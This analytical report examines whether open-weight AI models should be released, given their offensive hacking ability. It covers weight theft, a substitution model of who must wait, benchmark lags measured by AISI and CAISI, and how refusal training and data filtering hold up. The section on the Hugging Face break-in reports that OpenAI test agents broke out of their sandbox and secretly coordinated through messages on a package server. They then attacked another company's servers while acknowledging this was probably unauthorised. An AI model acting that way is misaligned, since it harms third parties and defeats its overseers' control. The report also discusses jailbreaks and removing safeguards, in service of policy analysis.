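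A state could also steal a closed model's weights, which might give it a better model than any it could download. RAND, an American research institute, devised a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had written that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using chains of unknown flaws, and that no leading developer's did.

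Much less capable attackers have broken into these companies too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Breaking into a company is easier than copying its weights, and no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly documented by the end of 2025. If theft is a serious risk, the obvious remedy is better security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that governments should require it.

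### A model of who has to wait

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) puts the substitution argument into equations. The paper considers a laboratory whose model is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the model behind a monitored service, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

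Restricting open weights affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly act when access is cheap and easy. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some can find substitutes too.

Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random. Each group has a rate, λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years, so a state with a rate of 3 waits four months on average. Every extra route, such as theft or a foreign model, adds to the rate and shortens the wait. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately, so the expected gain to each group at that date is:

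gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

Here, q is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to states and defenders, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from its release. If states find substitutes faster, withholding the model gives them a lead over defenders.

That doesn't yet make release a good idea, because a state may do more harm with a model than a defender can prevent. Commey therefore multiplies each group's gain by a conversion factor, φ, for the harm it causes or prevents per unit of capability. Over a chosen period, release comes out ahead if:

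φ(defenders) × gain(defenders) > φ(states) × gain(states) + φ(opportunists) × gain(opportunists) + I

The last term, I, is the lasting harm from being unable to recall the weights. The faster states can find substitutes, the less they gain from release, and if they are fast enough, release may become the better policy. If a state already has an adequate substitute, it gains nothing from release and its term is zero. But withholding is better, however fast states are, if opportunists would do enough damage or the lasting harm is great enough.

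Some invented numbers show how easily the answer changes. Suppose states take four months on average to find a substitute, defenders take two years, and opportunists never find one. The model is equally useful to all three (q = 1), and the period is one year. Without release, a state has a 95 percent chance of finding a substitute within the year, and a defender has a 39 percent chance. Suppose also that a unit of capability prevents 1 unit of harm when defenders have it, causes 2 units when a state has it, and causes 0.3 units when opportunists have it.

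| Case | Harm defenders prevent | Harm from states | Harm from opportunists | Net benefit of release, before lasting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.21 |
| States take a year on average | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| Opportunists do twice the harm | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Defenders also take four months | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.35 |

Release wins only in the first case, and a lasting cost above 0.21 would reverse that too.

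The result depends heavily on states finding substitutes faster than defenders do, and nobody has measured how quickly either group finds them. Commey also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. But when another developer publishes a good open-weight model, states and defenders can download it on the same day, which is closer to the last row of the table. The argument therefore requires that states can get substitutes in ways defenders can't, such as theft, fraudulent accounts or private access to a domestic developer's models.

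The basic version of Commey's model also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately, although many defenders lack the hardware or staff to run a large AI model. When Commey added delays to his standard case, immediate release with safeguards did better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders began using the AI model sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

Even without those delays, the best option under his standard values is to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights 1.72 years later, with immediate release with safeguards a close second. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since he capped the head start at two years and chose the values for illustration. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 percent, a head start in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent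 and minimally restricted release in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Permanent control was best in 32 percent of combinations with wider ranges and 8 percent with narrower ones.

Commey's equations also show that a head start is almost useless when states can find a substitute much faster than defenders can put protection in place. If defenders take two years on average and states take three months, a one-year head start gives a defender only an 11 percent chance of being protected before the state catches up, and a longer one barely improves those odds.

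### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest example of safeguards hindering a defender is from July 2026. Hugging Face, whose website is a central place to publish and download open-weight models, was investigating a break-in that turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI's own models, and closed models refused to help.

OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals and run them without the classifiers it uses for customers, to see their full ability. The models worked on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access but could install software through an internal package server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online.

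OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model the company had never planned to release. Copies of the model were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages on the package server. When engineers rebuilt the server after an outage, they wiped the messages without understanding their significance, and the agents soon set up a new message board.

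The agents looked for solutions to the test and worked out that Hugging Face might have them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online. The next day, agents used two unknown flaws to extract secrets from the company's servers and run commands on them. By 12 July, they had administrator-level access to several clusters. Most agents already had the answers they needed but continued because they wrongly expected the test to check how they had found the answers. In some of their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised.

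Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says staff first sent the attack logs to closed models through commercial services. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked them.

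Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. Analysis agents reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

Hugging Face still didn't know whose models were responsible when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and later gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models.

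The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work, but not how often. Hugging Face didn't name the providers that refused, and it has a commercial interest in open-weight models. Commey adds that nobody repeated the analysis with a closed model that didn't block the work, so it isn't clear how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a model they can run themselves chosen and tested before an emergency.

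Providers could fix part of the problem by approving investigators in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face afterwards. This wouldn't help a company that can't let stolen credentials leave its own machines. Commey suggests that such companies could run a vetted model privately, which wouldn't require the developer to publish the weights.

The incident also makes open weights look more dangerous, because the intruders were strong models with reduced safeguards and OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities soon. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expects the same but still opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because Hugging Face needed such a model.

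### American proposals

Governments have restricted hacking tools before, and it made defenders' work harder. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues write that the controls hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and paying foreign researchers to report them. After researchers and large software companies protested, the United States declined to implement the rule as written, and members narrowed it.

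Current American proposals are mostly about Chinese models. In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science official Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to listed foreign organisations. By mid-October the government hadn't listed any Chinese developer over the accusations, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

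Supporters see such penalties as a way to deter the theft of American technology. The penalties could slow future Chinese models if distillation matters as much as the House committees believe. Uren doubts that it matters that much, and cites OpenAI's Dean Ball, who didn't think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Penalties also wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

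In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose any use of Chinese models on their websites. The aim was to discourage dependence on these models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

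Two days after that report, the House committees called for the United States to build a competitive open-weight model, track where Chinese models are running and share more information about threats. They compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to install but very expensive to remove. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026), Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

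These measures address American dependence on China much more than foreign hacking. A Russian group can download GLM-5.3 regardless of what Airbnb must disclose on its website. But if disclosure rules or stricter measures made American companies avoid Chinese models, a company in Hugging Face's position might not have one ready. A strong American open-weight model would solve that problem, though foreign hackers could download it too.

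A Senate draft from September went further and would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The argument for this power is that a government can still prevent harm before a model is released. But the power would be most effective against American developers, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks only at certain chokepoints.

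### Signs of Chinese limits

China could do more to restrict the supply. In July, Uren cited reports that Beijing was considering export controls on AI technology, including open-weight models. He doubted that the Chinese government would long tolerate the release of powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. But that month, the chair's statement at China's World AI Conference endorsed international open-source development. Chinese companies have since published the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

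Chinese export controls could deprive Iranian and North Korean groups of future models, which American law can't easily do. But they would also deprive defenders outside China, while Chinese state groups might keep private access. For an organisation worried mainly about Chinese spies, withholding looks worst in this situation under Commey's model.

### Releasing in stages and profiling attackers

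Developers have options between publishing a model's weights to everyone and keeping them closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes matching a model's openness to its demonstrated safety. Developers would still publish most models freely. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, under a system like the one UK Biobank uses for sensitive medical data. Others could use the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

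Staged release would help some defenders without giving every criminal the weights. However, each approved download creates another place from which a state could steal them, and one leak would make the model public for good. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. When they wrote in July 2025, the industry had no common standard for deciding which models to publish. Z.ai's short delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a limited version of staged release.

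To set such thresholds, a developer needs to know which attackers it is worried about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing them before testing a model, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test could then give the model the tools and budget such an attacker would have.

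Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found that many described attackers vaguely or not at all. The AI company Magic gave one of the more specific descriptions, of someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly not published such descriptions, even though they can't correct a mistake after release.

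Profiling would make the substitution argument easier to test. A developer might find that its model adds little to a large intelligence service but a lot to a contractor with a small team. Zhang's taxonomy, from a master's project at Tsinghua University, is still a proposal and does not define how much risk is acceptable.

### The costs of a state's substitutes

Substitutes for a model that a developer withholds may be slow, expensive or worse than that model. A hacker who uses a closed model can lose the account and reveal targets to the provider. Stealing weights would probably take a major operation, which might fail, and the thieves would still need the hardware to run the model. Experienced hackers can work without AI, but they are scarce, and an intelligence service that had enough of them would have less reason to want AI agents. States without strong AI companies of their own have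 even fewer options.

The substitution argument is also much stronger against one developer acting alone than against several acting together. If Moonshot withholds a model, a state may be able to use one from Z.ai, but not if Z.ai withholds its models too. Coordinated restrictions could therefore cause a real delay even where a single company's decision would not. The United States and China currently show little sign of coordinating.

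Finally, a developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but publishing the weights is irreversible. Commey includes a penalty for this, but he assumes the laboratory commits to its policy at the start, so his analysis leaves out the benefit of waiting to learn how dangerous a release would be. Happe and colleagues expect autonomous hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, even if they eventually help defenders. If they are right, a temporary delay is easier to justify than a permanent ban, provided defenders can use the model in the meantime.

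## How far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking

Most public measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking come from AISI and CAISI, which tested the leading Chinese models several times in 2026. They found a fairly steady lag of about four to seven months, but the open-weight models got much better at hacking in the second half of the year.

### Short tasks and a long attack

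For its July comparison, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 called for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at a task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

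At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended corporate network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

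The steps get harder as the attack proceeds. According to the technology publication TechInformed, the model starts with reconnaissance and breaks into web applications, then steals passwords and spreads to other machines. Later it has to reverse-engineer software and tamper with the system the company uses to build its programs before it takes the data. A model that reaches step 16 on average has therefore done much less than half the work.

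On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

AISI bases its published lag of four to seven months on GLM-5.2, which trailed closed models by four months on the short tasks and seven on the range. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. A better harness might help with planning, but would probably help less with a missing skill.

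### From scores to months

AISI measures the gap as the number of months between the releases of an open-weight model and a closed model with about the same score, so the result depends on the choice of test. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Kimi led 50.5 to 42.2 on CVE-Bench, which involves attacking web applications with known flaws, but trailed 40.0 to 49.5 on Cybench, a collection of security puzzles.

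CAISI combines different tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. From the record of which models solved which tasks, it estimates an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model 400 points better solves it about 91 percent of the time. If the weaker model solves a harder task 10 percent of the time, the better one solves it about 53 percent of the time.

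CAISI also draws a straight line through the abilities of successive record-setting models. Such a line can turn a gap in ability into a lag:

lag in months = (ability on the closed-model line − ability of the open-weight model) ÷ points the line gains per month

If the closed-model line rises by 40 points a month and an open-weight model is 200 points below it at release, the lag is five months. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind also uses an index that combines many security tests.

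A trend line is less useful when progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An open-weight model that was on the trend line that month could still have been far behind the best closed model.

### A short lag and a large gap

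CAISI's assessment also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, and it shows how much closed models had improved in the intervening four months.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can within 300 messages. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult puzzles in which the model must break into a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

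Mythos Preview reached more than 2.5 times as many ExploitBench milestones as GLM-5.2. A defender told only that open-weight models were four months behind would have underestimated this difference.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best two of the four closed models that had already done so.

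Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, slightly more than in CAISI's earlier test. Shen reported an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Those models used an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 did so with none. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from this one benchmark.

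The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the weak exploits. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as American officials allege, those answers would have included little advanced hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block it. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, provider safeguards also slow hackers who never use a closed model, because they make it harder for other developers to copy that model's hacking abilities.

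### Kimi K3.1 Pro and better-defended networks

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests, on three ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones.

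Both models used the same harness and hacking tools, with up to 200 million tokens per attempt. Faisal gives AISI's figures for complete attacks:

| Range | Set-up and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Model starts inside; live antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled, cryptographically signed traffic | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Model starts outside without a password; patched machines, accounts with reduced privileges, one deliberately vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
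| Zero Energy | Strong security controls and no planted or known way to break in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Many of the failed attempts got a long way. On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. Mythos 5's best attempt at the advanced version reached step 21. AISI concluded that both models could attack networks like Doing Life by themselves and get around the antivirus software.

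Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The results support AISI's judgement that the models are comparable, but they don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. AISI also didn't test exploit development, Kimi K3's weakest area, in December, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be weak at it.

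Both models trail the best closed ones on Zero Energy, a cyber range. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

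AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes AISI hadn't intended to leave open. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do on its ranges before. The result is slightly less impressive than it sounds because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

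Coding scores could have given the very different impression that open-weight models had caught up at hacking. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which was already out when Kimi K3.1 Pro was announced.

### Which dates to count

The December lag also depends on which release dates one uses. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro four and a half months later, on 24 October. But Moonshot promised the weights only by 4 November. A group that wanted to run the model privately had to wait for them, so for such a group the lag was nearly five months.

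The starting date is also debatable. Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which selected defenders had been using since 7 April. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about seven months after the first closed model at that level. That gap is at the top of AISI's range from July.

### Why a steady lag still means more danger

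If open-weight models are always *L* months behind, their ability today equals that of closed models *L* months ago:

open(t) = closed(t − L)

Open-weight models then improve as fast as closed ones but never catch up. According to the website Tokenfeed, AISI estimated in February that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months.

Suppose a model's hacking ability is measured by the longest attack it can finish, in the hours an expert would need for the same work, and that this length doubles every 4.7 months. Suppose also that the best closed model can finish a 20-hour attack today and that open-weight models are five and a half months behind.

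| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 hours | 9 hours | 5.5 months |
| In a year | 117 hours | 52 hours | 5.5 months |

After a year, the open-weight model can finish attacks nearly six times as long as it could at the start, including many that no model could finish then. An organisation that doesn't improve its defences becomes easier to attack, even though the lag behind closed models hasn't changed.

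In June 2026, the best open-weight model typically completed about a third of the steps in an attack on a weakly defended network. By November, anyone could download a model that sometimes completed an attack on a network with antivirus software on every machine.

In July, AISI warned that the lag it had measured didn't predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The December result shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro has reproduced that jump on the ranges. This is one case, and the next jump could take longer to reproduce.

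AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so with a lag of four to seven months, a comparable open-weight model would appear between March and June.

### How the tests could mislead

AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' classifiers and other system-level safeguards before testing them. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, and it approximates what vetted customers get, but ordinary customers get versions that block much of the hacking work tested. The tests therefore exaggerate what a hacker loses by choosing an open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tasks, might even be more useful to a hacker than the public version of a stronger closed model.

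In July, AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. A state group could spend months improving a harness for one model. It could also retrain the model on hacking and perhaps restore whatever ability Moonshot had removed. The real lag is probably shorter than the measured one for a group with good engineers.

A faulty installation can also make an open-weight model look worse than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to use for its customers, and checked the installation by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two other benchmarks.

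Token limits can distort the comparison in either direction. An open-weight model that uses many tokens per step may run out before it gets stuck, which would make it look worse than it is. An equal token limit also favours closed models if the attacker is limited by money, because GLM-5.2's tokens are cheaper. But a limit can hide a closed model's lead by stopping the model while it is still making progress. On AISI's short tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens didn't change which closed models matched the open-weight ones, so the limit probably matters more on long attacks.

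Old benchmarks tend to make the lag look too short, because a test can't distinguish models that all score close to the maximum. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why some people saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench was also too easy for the best models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on it but only 39 percent on a version that used flaws from the previous three months.

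Every model's success rate is almost certainly higher on these ranges than it would be against a comparable real company, because the ranges have no active defenders and both Doing Life ranges contain planted routes. None of the three new ranges includes cloud services. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, partly because models may soon master ranges without them.

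It is less clear how active defenders would affect the lag. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 percent of the time at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were nearly equal at evading detection, at 52 and 51 percent. If attacks usually fail because they are detected, the best closed models may have a smaller advantage in real networks than on Zero Energy. But nobody has published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the Astra models in a network with people defending it.

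The measured lag is probably somewhat longer than the real lag for a skilled group that can't get a closed model without safeguards. The success rates on the ranges are probably higher than any group would achieve against real targets.

### States that need only moderate ability

If Uren is right that some hacking needs only a certain level of ability, the lag stops protecting a state's targets from that hacking once an open-weight model reaches that level. For some real operations, open-weight models had probably reached it by June. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign of September 2025 two months before releasing Opus 4.5, so the Chinese group used an older Claude model, which was probably no better at hacking than GLM-5.2. The hacker in Addis Ababa used two models, one of which was Opus 4.5. Similar test scores don't guarantee similar results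 in a real operation, but they make Uren's claim about ordinary hacking more plausible.

State hackers could also break into a network themselves, using stolen passwords or deceptive emails as they already know how to do, and leave the rest to agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded more often when it started inside the network, although the two Doing Life ranges also differ in other ways. RAND saw one AI model build on the progress a different model had made in a system, which saved time and money. A group could therefore combine several models, or return to a network whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

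A low success rate may be enough for a state with many possible targets. A model with a 30 percent chance of breaking into each of ten similar companies has a 97 percent chance of breaking into at least one, if the outcomes are independent. If the chance against each company is 10 percent, the chance of breaking into at least one is 65 percent. This calculation overstates the chance if a failed attack alerts the other companies, and having other targets doesn't help a spy who needs documents from one particular ministry.

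Open-weight models may be closest to closed ones at finding flaws. Epoch AI cites the security startup AISLE, which says that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and a hacker still has to exploit it. But a state with experienced exploit developers might only need a model to identify where flaws are likely to be.

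The lag still protects well-secured networks with no known weaknesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, and Irregular found that even GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets. To get into such a network, a state has to rely on its own experts, get access to a better closed model or wait for a better open-weight one.

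## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

Some developers try to make their open-weight models less useful for hacking. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or try to make its safeguards hard to undo through further training. They have to build these protections into the weights before publication, because they can't change the copies that people download.

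### What each measure can do in principle

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to comply. This suits a developer that wants to sell a good programming model and still refuse obvious criminals. It is weak against someone who holds the weights, because removing the refusals leaves the ability intact. Refusals also depend on recognising a harmful request, which is difficult because a hired security tester and a spy would ask for much the same code to exploit a flaw.

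Leaving material out of the training data should be a stronger safeguard than training the model to refuse, because removing a refusal can't bring back something the model never learned. It should work best for knowledge that is rare and has little to do with the model's other skills. Hacking knowledge is a poor fit because much of it is public and it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A group with the weights can also train the model on the missing material, and an experienced intelligence service probably has better material than the developer left out.

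Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to make harmful retraining either fail or damage the model so badly that it becomes useless. Of the three measures, only this one is designed to stop someone who already has the weights. But the developer has to finish the defence before publication, while attackers can study the weights for years and use techniques invented later. A defence that costs $10,000 to break might stop a hobbyist, but not an intelligence service. It might also obstruct legitimate retraining.

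### What the models refused

In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals), and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building working exploits, and it refused none.

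The main difference was that the exploit tasks contained no mention of a crime. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore hinder hackers who state their purpose, which a professional has no reason to do.

CAISI didn't test a copy without refusal training, so its results don't show whether removing the training would damage the model's hacking ability. Hackers may not need to remove it for exploit work, since GLM-5.2 got its ExploitBench score with that training in place.

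The safety non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

This agrees with Anthropic's comparison of Claude and GLM-5.3. SaferAI doesn't sell a competing model, but it does have a position in the debate. Its representative Henry Papadatos said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Some of Claude's refusals may also have come from classifiers on Anthropic's servers, so a downloadable Opus 4.7 might refuse less than the hosted version.

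British and American government tests of other Chinese models found few obstacles:

| Model | Tester | Work requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Occasional refusals, mainly in reverse engineering, which didn't prevent the tests |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious requests | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 exploit-building tasks | Refused none |
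| Kimi K3 | CAISI and AISI | Exploit building and a simulated network attack | Safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Attacks on three cyber ranges | Refused none |

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro in the spring, but only for ability and cost. According to a Just Security article, CAISI has also asked a DeepSeek model to help with hacking and internet fraud, and the model never refused.

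These results describe how the models behave before anyone tampers with them. They are weak evidence of how much effort a developer put into refusals in general, since a model might refuse to help build a bomb and still write exploits. A developer may want the model to accept exploit work, because security professionals are potential customers.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability as well as the requests it would accept. AsiaOne reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and from the environments in which it practised tasks by trial and error. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skill without publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

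*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) similarly recommends controlling specific dangerous abilities instead of whole models.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar build trained without the removal. Both took the company's own test, which involved finding and exploiting real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models:

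| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 9.5% |

If these figures are right, the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the rest of the new training had a much larger effect. The unfiltered build scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the released model scored 48 points higher.

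General coding skill probably explains much of this. To fix a bug, a programmer has to find where a program behaves differently from what its author intended. A hacker looking for a vulnerability does the same, then works out how to use the difference. Building an exploit also means writing code, running it, reading the error and trying again, which is how coding agents work. Moonshot AI used much more computing power to train Kimi K3.1 Pro by trial and error across hundreds of subjects, and it reports improvement in every one. A model that gets better at long programming jobs is likely to get better at writing exploits even if it never practises them.

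Moonshot's results also don't show what would happen if a developer kept hacking material out of training from the start, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training. Kimi K3 could already complete an attack on a simulated corporate network, and filtering the later training material wouldn't remove what it had learned.

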